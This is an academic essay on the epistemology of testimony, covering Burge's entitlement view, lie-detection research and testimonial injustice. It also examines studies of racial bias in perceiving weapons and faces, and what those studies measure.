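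Burge now calls the warrant for believing others empirical, "but barely empirical". He keeps the Acceptance Principle and his view that it has an a priori basis. Majors thinks Burge's explanation of the principle needs very little revision. The warrant is still an entitlement, since a hearer who has to perceive a sentence doesn't have to reason from it. So nothing changes for the traveller, whose warrant was never a candidate for being a priori.

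### Can hearers tell who is lying?

Even if no argument from the nature of reason succeeds, the traveller's belief is entitled only if accepting what people say is reliable in normal conditions. A critic of the principle could say that accepting what people say is reliable only because hearers constantly filter out liars. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), holds that a hearer should keep assessing the speaker's trustworthiness throughout their exchange. How much that would help depends on how well people can judge who is trustworthy.

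People are not very good at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 judges tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment or training. The judges correctly classified about 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies. When half the messages were lies, they were right 54 per cent of the time overall, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

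Suppose that a hearer with this ability receives 1,000 messages, of which 900 are true and 100 are lies.

| | True | Lies | Total | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged honest | 549 | 53 | 602 | 91% |
| Judged to be lies | 351 | 47 | 398 | 88% |
| All messages | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

If he accepts every message, 90 per cent of what he accepts is true. If he accepts only the messages he judges honest, the figure rises to about 91 per cent, but he rejects 351 truths along with 47 lies. About 88 per cent of the messages he takes to be lies are true. His suspicion is very weak evidence of a lie, and it should barely lower his confidence that a message is true. With these rates, a message he judges to be a lie is more likely false than true only if fewer than about 55 per cent of all messages are true.

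The result depends on how common lies are, which Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014) partly addresses. Levine thinks that people normally don't even consider whether someone is lying until something prompts them, such as an obvious motive, a story that doesn't fit the facts or a warning from someone else. He thinks this makes sense because most people are honest most of the time. He also thinks that people usually discover lies through outside evidence, often long afterwards. His theory is very close to Burge's view, which also makes acceptance the default unless there are reasons for doubt. But Levine's theory describes how people form beliefs, and the fact that they form them this way doesn't make it a good way to do so.

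A newer study supports him on honesty. In *Unpacking Variation in Lie Prevalence*, Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2022) had 632 people record their lies for 91 days. The participants reported 116,366 lies, about 7 per cent of their communication, and almost 90 per cent of the lies were white lies. About three-quarters of the participants lied rarely throughout, while a few people told most of the lies. If these figures are right, the 90 per cent in the table is roughly right for lies in general, but too low for some speakers and much too high for others. People who lie a lot may also be the least willing to report it.

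We can't learn how honest people are from laboratory studies of lie detection, because the experimenters decide how many of the messages will be lies. We also learn little from them about hearers who know the speaker, can ask questions or have some idea of the facts. *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (Blair, Levine and Shaw, 2010) reports that judges given background information about the situation were right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for judges without it. This helps the reductionist's case, since it means that independent knowledge improves hearers' judgements. Suppose that hearers are 75 per cent accurate on truths and lies alike, and that 90 per cent of messages are true. A hearer who accepts only what he judges honest will then be right about 96 per cent of the time. But three-quarters of the messages he rejects will still be true,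 so even he should treat his suspicions as a reason to check.

Moreover, most of these experiments are about lies, but an honest speaker can also be wrong. The passer-by may sincerely believe that the station is on the second street on the left because it was there before the town moved it. Skill at reading faces would not help the traveller detect that mistake. The experiments also measure success in a laboratory, whereas Burge's test concerns the conditions that shaped our competence with language. It is reasonable to think that children mostly learn to talk among people who tell them the truth, but neither the deception experiments nor the diaries measure that. How often hearers doubt some speakers more than others because of who they are is a separate question.

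### Relying on a computer

Burge extended his view to computers in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, and the proof was too long for anyone to check by hand. Some philosophers concluded that mathematics had become partly experimental. Burge argued that a person could still be warranted a priori in accepting a computer's result. The machine's intelligible output can be a sign of the reasoning of the people who designed and programmed it, so the machine doesn't have to be rational itself, and it has no interests that would give it a reason to lie. On the revised view that Burge published in 2013, the warrant for accepting a particular result has to be at least barely empirical, since the mathematician must read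 it off a screen or a page. She can still rely on the result without first proving that the computer is reliable, as long as she has no reason for doubt, such as a known fault in the program. The argument is strongest where the computer carries out steps that people could in principle take themselves, because only then is it clear whose reasoning the output is a sign of.

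## Prejudice in deciding whom to believe

Suppose the passer-by who gives the traveller directions has a foreign accent. He takes her for a newcomer who can't know the town, walks the other way and misses his train. Her directions were right, and she has lived there for thirty years. Under the Acceptance Principle, he was entitled to believe her unless he had stronger reasons not to, and he had only a doubt prompted by her accent.

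To judge that doubt, we need to know how people come to trust or distrust a speaker. Miranda Fricker's *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) gives the best-known account. (Elizabeth Fricker, who thinks that hearers should keep assessing speakers, is a different philosopher.) Miranda Fricker holds that hearers judge a speaker's credibility spontaneously and need stereotypes to do it. By "stereotype" she means only a generalisation about a social group, and she thinks relying on an accurate one can be entirely proper.

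Boncompagni (2021) explains in *Prejudice in Testimonial Justification* that Fricker models judgements about whom to believe on moral perception. A kind person sees at once that a remark has hurt someone, and a good listener hears just as directly that a speaker is trustworthy. People acquire this sensitivity by training, and further training can improve it. Fricker calls the virtue of noticing and neutralising one's prejudices "testimonial justice".

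### Why credibility judgements fall under entitlement

On Fricker's picture, the traveller hears the passer-by's accent and she strikes him as unreliable, much as a flick of brown strikes the birdwatcher as a wren. He doesn't reason that she is foreign and that foreigners rarely know this town. If he did, his doubt would rest on a reason. By Burge's strict test, neither a perception nor a learned association is a reason, so any warrant the judgement has is an entitlement. That warrant requires both good hearing and a reliable step from "foreign accent" to "unreliable".

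Fricker objects to the idea that hearers are entitled by default to accept what they hear, because she thinks it leaves their critical faculties "in snooze mode" until something activates them. Goldberg (2010), in *Comments on Miranda Fricker's Epistemic Injustice*, replies that this objection works at best against the most permissive view, on which a hearer is entitled to believe a speaker as long as there happen to be no grounds for doubt. Stricter views may also require that the hearer would probably have noticed any such grounds, or even that he recognises that there are none.

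Goldberg assumes that hearers would be unreliable if they weren't alert, and so places Burge nearer to these stricter views. The experiments on lie detection make that assumption doubtful, since watching the speaker hardly helped people detect lies.

Goldberg also puts a dilemma to Fricker. Suppose the traveller had heard the passer-by as credible and believed her. If her seeming credible was his reason, Fricker's account involves inference, which Fricker denies. If it wasn't, he seems to need a default entitlement to rely on it, which Fricker also rejects. Goldberg guesses that Fricker would accept the entitlement. This is the better choice on Burge's account too, because a sense of who is credible can work in the background without supplying a premise.

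### The trial of Tom Robinson

Fricker's central example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, an all-white jury tries a young black man, Tom Robinson, for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat her led with his left fist, but Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a childhood accident. In fact, she tried to kiss him and he ran away.

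Robinson can hardly say anything that helps him. If he mentions the kiss, the jurors will think he is a presumptuous liar, and if he doesn't, they are even more likely to convict him. When the prosecutor asks why he did odd jobs for Ewell without pay, he answers that he felt sorry for her. The jurors won't tolerate a black man pitying a white person, so he loses whatever trust they had in him, and they find him guilty.

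Fricker insists that the jurors in *To Kill a Mockingbird* really believe Tom Robinson is guilty. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, ends his speech by murmuring "In the name of God, believe him", which would make little sense if they secretly did. Fricker calls the jurors' treatment of Robinson testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Such a prejudice is a widespread association between a social group and a disparaging trait, and it resists counterevidence because of some ethically bad feeling.

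Other mistakes about credibility are innocent. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man online, finds him listed under medical sciences and so gives little weight to his views on moral philosophy. He is also an ethicist, but works in a medical department. Fricker thinks the first ethicist does him no real injustice, even if her search was hopelessly careless.

By Burge's standard, the jurors' belief that Robinson is lying is unwarranted. A juror who infers it from the premise that black people lie has a reason, but the premise is itself unwarranted and so cannot warrant his belief. A juror who simply hears Robinson as a liar relies on an association that was never reliable, because black witnesses in Maycomb County were no more likely to lie than white ones. He is like the sea creature at home, whose vision is unreliable in the surroundings that shaped it. The evidence about Robinson's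 arm is also a defeater for both jurors' beliefs.

### Whether a prejudiced doubt cancels the entitlement

The jurors might still have been entitled to believe Robinson. Suppose a juror shares the town's prejudice but finds himself believing Robinson anyway. If every sincere doubt outweighed his entitlement to believe a speaker, his true belief would be unwarranted. The more prejudiced he was, the fewer people he would be entitled to learn from, so prejudice would excuse him from listening.

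On Burge's view, the juror's doubt has no warrant, so it can't defeat his entitlement to believe Robinson. The other eleven jurors are also entitled to believe Robinson, though they don't. One problem with this answer is that the juror's beliefs conflict, like those of the boy who believes in the witch, and this may keep him from knowing that what Robinson says is true.

A bigger problem is that an entitlement is only a permission, whereas Finch tells the jurors that they have a duty. Burge can criticise them for believing that Robinson is guilty while ignoring evidence that he isn't. But on Burge's view, a traveller who ignores the passer-by's directions and forms no belief about the station breaks no rule about belief. Fricker can criticise the traveller, because she thinks a hearer must give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence supports.

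Boncompagni suggests that prejudice keeps a speaker's words from counting as evidence, and so isn't a defeater. She compares it to Wittgenstein's hinges, the things people take for granted that settle what can count as evidence. Carbon dating won't change the mind of a king who grew up believing that the world began at his birth, since he will say that the carbon began then too. Hearers normally take it for granted that a speaker is trustworthy. If they instead take it for granted that "people like him" are not, nothing he says counts as evidence for them.

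This helps to explain why the evidence about the arm had so little effect. But Boncompagni defines hinges as unjustified and unjustifiable, and she treats ordinary trust as a hinge too, so it is hard to say why trust is epistemically better than the prejudice that replaces it. Burge can say that trust is reliable in normal conditions and the prejudice isn't. The two accounts are compatible if Boncompagni's describes how a prejudice keeps people from using an entitlement they still have.

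### Prejudices learned from trusted people

In *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, Endre Begby argues that a prejudiced person may have responded correctly to the evidence. He discusses Solomon, a character from a book by Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming village and believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thinking, because people he trusts have told him so and no woman he knows has shown any talent for it. Arpaly and Fricker agree that he isn't to blame yet. He then goes to university, meets women who are plainly good at abstract thinking, and keeps his belief. They say he is now prejudiced because he is ignoring evidence.

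Begby replies that Solomon needn't be ignoring anything. Solomon's belief is generic, like the belief that ducks lay eggs, which is true although male ducks don't. He thinks that women are typically worse than men at abstract thinking, not that every woman is worse than every man. He also thinks that a few women are very good at it, and he would expect to meet those few at a university.

This defence has limits. Suppose Solomon thinks that 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women are able enough for university, that equal numbers apply, and that the university picks at random from the able applicants. He can test his belief against the proportion of women there, though not by meeting one brilliant woman. A quarter of the students should be women if he is right, and half if the sexes are equally able.

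Solomon is about 1,000 times likelier to find 24 women among the first 48 students he meets if the sexes are equal than if his figures are right. After meeting them, he should be only about 2 per cent sure of his figures, even if he began 95 per cent sure, with equality as the only alternative. But if he had thought that 20 per cent of women were able enough, he would have expected 40 per cent of the students to be women. Meeting 24 out of 48 is less than three times likelier if the sexes are equal than if that view is right. So Begby is right that the evidence may force Solomon to narrow the gap without closing it, at least for some time.

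One can object that Solomon should have looked for more evidence. Begby grants that this objection has some force, but he points out that almost everyone is guilty of the same failure. Few people who think used-car salesmen are dishonest have ever checked. We may simply have been luckier than Solomon in the stereotypes we grew up with.

Napolitano's *Prejudice, generics, and resistance to evidence* builds on the point that generic statements can be true in different ways. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true although only a small percentage of them do. If Solomon's belief were like that, even a high proportion of able women wouldn't refute it. But it would also give him little reason to doubt any particular woman, just as the statement about mosquitoes gives you little reason to think that a particular mosquito carries the virus. A prejudice that tolerates more counterexamples is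 therefore a weaker defeater.

McKenna's *Prejudice*, a review of Begby's later book on the subject, summarizes the book's thesis as saying that prejudiced beliefs are usually false but people may be justified in holding them. Whether Solomon is warranted in Burge's sense depends on how we describe the source of his belief. If the source is accepting what people say, which is presumably reliable in normal conditions, he is as entitled to his belief as the wife was to hers about the threatening stranger. If it is accepting what the villagers say about women, it is unreliable and he isn't entitled.

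The choice between a broad and a narrow description also affects the people in the remote valley who learned from their elders that left-handed people steal. They lack warrant only on the narrow description. Burge's answer to the generality problem favours the broad one, since people presumably understand speech in the same way whatever it is about. But he also ties reliability to a belief's content, which favours the narrow one.

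Even if Solomon is entitled to his stereotype of women, it seldom outweighs his reason for believing a particular woman. When a woman in his class proves a theorem on the blackboard, his beliefs about women in general are very weak evidence about her, and Begby agrees that he must recognise her intelligence. But if a woman he has just met tells him that an argument is invalid, his stereotype may be all he has to go on, and it may then be a partial defeater of her testimony. In that case, he could doubt a truthful person without making any epistemic mistake. Fricker similarly allows that people may commit testimonial injustice blamelessly if their society gives them no means of recognising the prejudice.

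### Acting on a stereotype that one doesn't believe

Two men in a lunchroom are trying to remember the title of a novel by Bret Easton Ellis. A woman at the table tells them twice that it is *Rules of Attraction*, but they take no notice. Then one of the men "remembers" the title. Björkholm (2025), in *Implicit Bias, Epistemic Injustice, and Pragmatic Stereotypes*, asks how this could happen if both men sincerely believe that women know as much as men do.

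Björkholm answers that people in conversation rely on unstated assumptions. Someone whose partner asks for tomatoes will buy red ones, because both take it for granted that tomatoes are red. Stereotypes about social groups can become such assumptions too. People can accept a stereotype, in the sense of being disposed to talk and behave as if it were true, without believing it or deciding to accept it. So the men may act as if a woman had nothing to contribute. Fricker also thinks that people may very often commit testimonial injustice despite their beliefs.

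The man's mistake in this case comes when he hears the remark, since a hearer can only be entitled to accept what he has taken in. There is no prejudiced belief to evaluate and no doubt that could be a defeater. But if his sudden memory actually came from the woman's remark, he has a good belief from testimony and is wrong only about its source.

Björkholm's example is invented, however, and the two men may ignore everyone because they are hungry. To tell whether a stereotype is the cause, one would have to check whether they ignore other men as often.

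### Too much trust

A speaker with the accent of an expensive school may get more credibility than he deserves. Fricker doesn't normally count this as an injustice to him, since nobody has slighted him as a knower. She makes an exception for someone so flattered since childhood that he can no longer take criticism. She also denies that a speaker with excess credibility has taken more than his fair share, because credibility isn't scarce like money, and a hearer only has to match it to the evidence.

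Jennifer Lackey's *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) argues that this rule is epistemically and morally inadequate, partly because it can't rule out what Lackey calls distributive testimonial injustice. In such cases, as Björkholm puts it, credibility is "unequally and improperly distributed within a group". The trial supports Lackey on this point. The jurors can't believe both Ewell and Robinson, so if they trust Ewell too much, they trust Robinson too little. Fricker herself calls the trial a "zero-sum contest".

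The jurors were entitled to believe Ewell when she began to speak, as they would be with anyone. They lost that entitlement when they learned about Robinson's arm. So they were not entitled to believe her story, and they did not use their entitlement to believe Robinson.

A harder case is a listener so impressed by an accent that he would believe anything the speaker said, when the speaker happens to be truthful and gives no sign of lying. He is entitled to his belief on Goldberg's most permissive version of the default, but not on the stricter ones, because he wouldn't have noticed a sign of lying if there had been one. The stricter verdict seems right for him, but it would also count against the three-year-olds who kept believing an experimenter about a hidden sticker, and Burge wants young children to be able to learn from what they hear.

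### What the experiments measure

The traveller's mistake is one that Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, tried to produce in a laboratory. Thirty native speakers of American English listened to 45 trivia statements, such as that a giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can. Native speakers had recorded some of them, and people with mild or heavy foreign accents the rest. After each statement the listener marked a point on a 14-centimetre line that ran from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The average mark was at 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones. (These figures leave out two participants who guessed what the experiment was about.)

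To keep prejudice from affecting the results, the experimenters made clear that the speakers were only reading aloud what someone else had written. Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that listeners mistake the effort of understanding an accent for a sign that the statement is false. In a second experiment, they told 27 people beforehand that the study was about this effect. Mild accents then made no difference to the ratings (7.52 cm, against 7.47 cm for native speakers), but statements in a heavy accent still averaged only 6.9 cm.

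The experiments measured ratings rather than beliefs. A listener who marked the line near its middle, at 7 cm, probably believed neither that the statement was true nor that it was false. In the first experiment the accents moved the average by only about 5 per cent of the line. The listeners also weren't deciding whether to take a speaker's word, because no one was vouching for the statements.

If Lev-Ari and Keysar are right about the cause, the effect is also closer to Fricker's innocent error than to testimonial injustice. They suggest that people learn to associate ease of processing with truth because true statements are repeated more often and so become easier to process. That association may be fairly reliable among speakers who are all equally easy to follow. But an accent makes a sentence harder to follow whether or not it is true, so a listener who knows that the accent caused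 the difficulty has an undermining defeater for the impression that the statement is false.

Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Other psychologists ran three studies with almost the same method and found that accented speech was no less credible. Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl (2017), in *Credibility of native and non-native speakers of English revisited*, had six native and six non-native speakers record the original statements and played them to non-native listeners. Barlow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, count this study among those that found accented speech less credible.

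Barlow and colleagues' own experiment closely replicated a 2021 study by Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari, who had reported that people trust non-native speakers more after exposure to a foreign accent. In the replication, neither a Polish accent nor previous exposure changed how true the statements seemed. FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust in What Nonnative Speakers Say*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the replication as failed. But the accent didn't make the statements harder to understand, and Lev-Ari and Keysar's explanation predicts an effect only when an accent does that. The effect of accent on belief is probably small, and may appear only with accents that are hard to follow.

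All these experiments varied the speaker's accent, not race or gender. *Implicit bias and prejudice* describes an experiment in which white participants blinked more and made less eye contact when they talked to a black partner than to a white one. In a related study, the black partners noticed the discomfort, though the white participants didn't know they were showing it. These results are evidence of tension, but they don't show whether the white participants believed their black partners less. A direct test of Fricker's account would have speakers of different races or genders say the same thing in their own name, and record what the hearers do, such as which street they take.

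### How far to correct one's own judgement

Pasnau (2020), in *Bias and interpersonal skepticism*, complains that philosophers have said much about the ethics, politics and psychology of prejudice but relatively little about its epistemology, although epistemic injustice is essentially a problem about knowledge. This is broadly fair, though Goldberg and Begby had already worked on the epistemology. Pasnau also finds openly racist juries less instructive than subtler bias, because their moral failings overshadow their epistemic ones. But such juries are more instructive than he allows, because they are a good test of whether a doubt needs warrant to be a defeater.

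Subtler cases raise the question of how much to correct for bias. Pasnau discusses Daniel Kelly and Erica Roedder's example of a white professor who thinks a black student's paper deserves 89 out of 100. They advise him to consider giving 90 or 91, just as he would allow for an optical illusion that makes circles look too small. Pasnau objects that we can measure a circle, but the professor can't measure how much bias is in this mark. He may already have raised the mark without noticing. Everything he knows about the paper itself points to 89, while the evidence of bias is about people in general.

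Pasnau thinks it is better to gather more evidence by rereading the paper, comparing it with a similar one or asking someone else to mark it, though bias can affect these checks too. Likewise, the traveller can't work out how much more he should trust a woman with a foreign accent, but he can look at a map.

Sometimes we have to decide whom to believe without an independent way to check what they say. Pasnau imagines a department about to vote on hiring a man. Marie has heard worrying things about how he treated women in the past, while Tony vouches for him. Their colleague Adam tries to be fair and finds Tony much more convincing. Adam could allow for a bias against Marie, but his sense of what is plausible also comes from a lifetime of believing some people more readily than others, and he can't go back and check all of that.

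Yang, in *The Landscape of Bias*, argues that training individual hearers to be more open-minded is not enough, because people often can't consciously control whom they find credible. Yang recommends changing institutions, such as by including a wider range of people in decisions and giving people legal means to challenge biased judgements of their credibility. In Maycomb County, a jury that wasn't all white would have been a start.

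## Biased social beliefs that begin in perception

Unlike the jurors at Tom Robinson's trial, who had plenty of time to think again, a bystander who sees a man take something dark out of his pocket may have less than a second before she shouts that he has a gun. Suppose the object is a phone, and she wouldn't have made the mistake if the man had been white. His race may have made the phone look like a gun to her. Or the phone may have looked like a phone, or like nothing in particular, and his race led her to believe it was a gun anyway. Or she may have shouted "gun" without believing it was one.

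Burge evaluates the whole process that produces a belief, so an evaluator has to know where the bias entered that process. If the bias affected only what a person shouted and not what she believed, there is no false belief to evaluate.

### Seven ways to mistake pliers for a gun

Much of the research on this question goes back to an experiment by the psychologist Keith Payne (2001). He briefly showed people a man's face, black or white, and then an object that they had to classify as a gun or a hand tool. *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat* reports that participants identified guns faster, and tools more slowly, after a black face than after a white one. When Payne hurried them, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a black face.

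Siegel's *Bias and Perception* lists seven ways a person looking at pliers could come to press "gun". In two of them, the bias changes how the pliers look. In one, which philosophers call cognitive penetration, the stereotype acts directly on the person's experience, so the pliers look exactly like a gun. In the other, it draws attention to the metal and away from the shape, so they look somewhat like a gun.

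In four other cases, the bias affects what the person makes of the experience. Someone may see pliers and disbelieve their eyes, judge without consulting what they see, be wrong about what their own experience is like, or judge before they have seen enough detail. In the remaining case, the person sees pliers and presses the wrong button. Siegel calls this disowned behaviour because the person immediately regards the answer as a mistake.

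| Where the bias enters | The pliers | What the evaluator should examine |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Look like a gun | Whether this way of seeing is reliable in normal conditions |
| Step from perception to belief | Look like pliers, or unclear, but the person believes "gun" | Whether that step is reliable |
| Response only | Look like pliers, and the person believes "pliers" but presses "gun" | The action, since the belief is true and may well be entitled |

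When a stereotype changes how the pliers look in either of Siegel's two ways, the person's thinking has influenced their vision. Yang suggests that vision could also become biased on its own, by learning assumptions from what people usually see. In 1963, Segall and colleagues reported that Europeans were more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than Africans and Filipinos. They suggested this was because Europeans grow up among walls and right-angled corners, where lines that meet like arrowheads usually show how far away an edge is. Their study had flaws, but Yang says later studies confirmed the result. A visual system might similarly learn to interpret an unclear shape as a weapon when it appears with a black face, even in someone who has no prejudiced beliefs.

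Burge doubts that vision represents things like guns as such, and Yang's proposal doesn't require it to. Vision could get the shape of the pliers wrong, and the person would then move from the shape to "gun" by a learned association, as the birdwatcher does with her wren. So a belief that someone is holding a gun can go wrong in perception and again in the step from shape to "gun".

### Giving people a second chance to answer

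In 2005, Payne and two colleagues tested whether people really saw a gun by asking them twice. Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues describe the experiments in *Stereotypic Vision* (2015). The object appeared for 200 milliseconds before another image covered it, and participants had to answer within 500 milliseconds. They could then answer again with no time limit. Their hurried answers were biased, but their second answers were almost perfect, and the few remaining errors didn't depend on the race of the face. They must therefore have seen the tools well enough to recognise them. Siegel concludes from a later experiment of this kind that disowned behaviour is probably the best explanation of Payne's results.

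In 2002, Joshua Correll and three colleagues introduced an experimental video game in which a man appears in a park or on a city street, holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet or phone. The player must quickly press "shoot" if the man is armed and "don't shoot" if he isn't. Players tend to shoot armed black men faster than armed white men, and to take longer to press "don't shoot" for unarmed black men than for unarmed white men. When the deadline is very short, they also mistakenly shoot more unarmed black men than unarmed white men. *Priors and prejudice*, a review of research on how groups perceive each other, notes that the bias is stronger in players whom experimenters have led to associate black faces with danger.

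Pressing "shoot" doesn't show that a player believes the man is armed. Players usually gain 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, and lose 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for sparing an armed one. If a player thinks the man is armed with probability p, shooting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) points on average, and not shooting is worth 5(1 − p) − 40p. Shooting is worth more whenever p is above a third, so a player who is 60 per cent sure that the man is unarmed still scores more on average by shooting. The points are the same for black and white men, so they don't explain the bias.

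In their 2015 paper, Correll and colleagues let players of the game answer a second time, as Payne had. The 54 people whose responses they analysed saw each armed or unarmed man for only 175 milliseconds. After their hurried answer, the players saw the question "Actually shoot or don't shoot?" and could take as long as they liked to respond. They made fewer errors the second time, but the racial bias was about as strong as before. They still shot more unarmed black men than unarmed white men, and spared more armed white men than armed black men.

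The difference from Payne's result probably comes from the pictures. Payne showed a large object on a plain background, while Correll's players had to find a small one in a crowded scene. Jennifer Eberhardt and colleagues (2004) had used unclear pictures too. They showed people faces too briefly to notice, and then an object that gradually emerged from visual noise. After black faces, people recognised guns and knives sooner than harmless objects. They identified the objects correctly, so a bias can also help someone reach a true belief earlier.

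Correll and colleagues conclude that a phone in a black man's hand can actually look like a gun. But the second answer rules out only a slip of the finger. After 175 milliseconds, a player may have seen only a small dark thing and then guessed from the man's race what it was. In that case, the visual impression was vague but accurate, and the bias came in afterwards. More time to answer wouldn't help, because the player has nothing more to look at.

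Another of their experiments fits this explanation at least as well. They tracked the eyes of 39 students during the game. People see fine detail only within about one degree of where they are looking. When the students responded to an armed man, they were looking on average 1.41 degrees from the gun if he was white and 2.03 degrees if he was black. The racial difference was smaller with unarmed men (1.78 degrees for white men and 2.11 for black men). The students judged black men from a blurrier view, which is close to what Siegel calls hasty judgement.

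### Separating evidence from readiness to shoot

Psychologists have also used a mathematical model, the drift diffusion model, to find out where race enters the decision. It treats a decision as a running tally of noisy evidence. The tally starts between two thresholds, one for "shoot" and one for "don't shoot", and the player answers when it reaches either one. Race could move the starting point closer to "shoot", which would bias players toward shooting before they had learned anything about the object. Or it could change the drift rate, the average strength of the incoming evidence.

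Error rates alone can't tell these apart. Suppose that the thresholds are one unit apart, the tally starts halfway between them, and the noise has a standard size. If the evidence from a phone pushes toward "don't shoot" with average strength v, the chance of shooting by mistake is

1 / (1 + eᵛ).

The player shoots 28 per cent of unarmed men when v is 0.95 and 31 per cent when v is 0.8. The rate would also rise to 31 per cent if v stayed at 0.95 and the tally started at 0.535 instead of 0.5. Response times distinguish the two changes, because a head start causes extra mistakes mainly among the fastest answers, while weaker evidence causes them among slow answers too.

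Correll and colleagues applied this model to data from 45 people in Denver. The starting point was almost the same for black and white men, but the drift rate, or how fast evidence builds up, differed. Evidence for "shoot" built up faster when an armed man was black (3.20, against 2.62 for armed white men). Evidence for "don't shoot" built up faster when an unarmed man was white (1.86, against 1.34 for unarmed black men), though that difference could more easily have arisen by chance.

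Pleskac, Cesario and the psychologist David Johnson (2017), in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, examined four more sets of data, from 56, 116, 38 and 108 white students. The 108 students in the last set shot 31 per cent of the unarmed black men and 28 per cent of the unarmed white men, and failed to shoot 22 per cent of the armed black men and 24 per cent of the armed white men. Again, race affected the evidence and not the starting point. When all four sets were combined, the effect on evidence was clear only for armed men. The students were also slightly more cautious with black men, gathering a little more evidence before they decided.

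These results count against the view that players are merely readier to shoot black men, but they don't show that the guns looked different. In the model, "evidence" is anything that moves the tally, and Pleskac and colleagues think the players use both the object and the man as evidence. If they are right, a player may see the object accurately and then treat the man's skin colour as a sign of what he is holding. The fault would lie in the step from perception to belief, where the birdwatcher's skill also lies.

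Later work suggests that people may not all go wrong at the same point. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025) had 372 people do Payne's task, Correll's game and the Implicit Association Test, which infers associations from how fast people sort words and pictures. They matched the three procedures as closely as they could. The models' estimates of each person's automatic and controlled processing agreed well across tasks, but their estimates of racial bias agreed only moderately, so a person's bias in one task does not reliably predict their bias in another. Laukenmann's dissertation compared several models and favoured one in which people start with an automatic response and may then override it by identifying the object. That would put the bias mostly in the response. But if participants engage in racial profiling, race also affects how they tell the objects apart.

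### Skin, size and brain activity

In a 2006 experiment by Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji, participants matched the shade of a face to a patch of grey. According to Siegel, participants chose a darker or lighter patch depending on the racial label under the face. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2015 that race wasn't responsible for the effect. They blurred the pictures enough to hide the features people use to tell race, and the "black" face still looked darker. Something else in the picture, such as the pattern of light and shade, must have contributed.

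Siegel asks whether this settles the matter if the effect was stronger in the original pictures. Suppose the black face looked ten steps darker when clear and four when blurred. Race can't explain the four steps, but it might explain the other six, unless blurring removed some other relevant detail. The blurring also doesn't explain how a label could have any effect, since changing a word doesn't change the picture above it. But the label effect may not be perceptual, because a person who reads "black" may choose a darker patch that they think should match, even if the face looks no darker to them.

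The same doubt applies to judgements of size and age. Wilson and colleagues (2017) found that people judged a man to be bigger and stronger when they took him to be black than when they took an equally big and strong man to be white. In a 2014 study by Phillip Goff and colleagues, police officers and college students estimated the ages of boys aged 10 to 17 from photographs. When they read that the boy had committed a felony, they overestimated the ages of black boys by at least four years, and of white and Latino boys by two. These errors are large and have serious consequences, but people can overestimate a boy's age without him looking any older to them.

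Brain imaging can provide evidence that doesn't rely on people's reports. Jon Freeman, DongWon Oh and Henna Vartiainen scanned 31 people and tested another 422 online, according to Columbia University's *Racial Stereotypes Can Make Us See Weapons Where They Don’t Exist* (2025). When a tool followed a black man's face, activity in parts of the brain that process objects became more like the activity that weapons produce. The larger this shift, the longer people took to classify the tool correctly. The preprint, *Racial stereotypes bias the neural representation of objects towards perceived weapons*, locates the shift in a region involved in the visual perception of objects.

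This is the best evidence so far that the bias reaches vision, although activity in a visual region doesn't directly show how the tool looked to anyone. It needn't conflict with Payne's finding that second answers were nearly perfect. Most participants still classified the tools correctly, only a few milliseconds late, so the distortion probably passed quickly. On Burge's account, a person who hesitates for a moment and then sees that the tool is a drill can still be entitled to believe it is one. The distortion matters most when someone has to form a belief before it passes.

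### Finding where the bias came in

An evaluator can borrow the experimenters' methods:

1. Ask the person again, without hurry, but don't let them look again. If they change their mind at once, they had probably seen the thing correctly, and the bias affected their response or a very brief judgement.
2. Let them take a longer look. If they only now correct themselves, they either judged too soon or misperceived something unclear.
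3. Ask how the thing looked instead of what it was, for example by having them pick its outline from several. If they pick a wrong outline, the bias may have been in perception.
4. Tell them the truth, and ask whether the thing still looks the same. The Müller-Lyer lines go on looking unequal to someone who has measured them. A look that persists in this way belongs to perception.

None of these checks is conclusive. Johnson (2023), in *Unconscious Perception and Unconscious Bias*, warns that reports of experience are prone to response bias, and this includes answers about outlines. The fourth check can support an effect on perception but cannot rule one out, because if an expectation had made the phone look like a gun, telling the person it was a phone might remove both the expectation and the appearance. The evaluator would also do well to repeat the check with the pictured person's race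 hidden, as Firestone and Scholl did, in case the picture itself is causing the effect.

The man on the train had all evening to correct himself, so his belief was not a slip. Suppose another passenger filmed the carriage and the man watches the film. If the stranger's face now looks ordinary to him, it may have looked menacing at the time, or he may have jumped to a conclusion. But if he points at the stranger's blank expression and says, "Look how angry he is", the bias is probably in how he sees the face.

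### Johnson on biases that track statistics

The best-documented bias in perceiving people is the other-race effect, which involves no stereotype of this kind. People recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races. Johnson (2024), in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias*, explains that the effect appears within the first six months of life, as babies become better at telling apart the sorts of faces they see most. Zhou et al. (2020) found that the brain begins to sort other-race faces by race earlier than it does same-race faces, and that this activity predicts how biased people's face recognition is.

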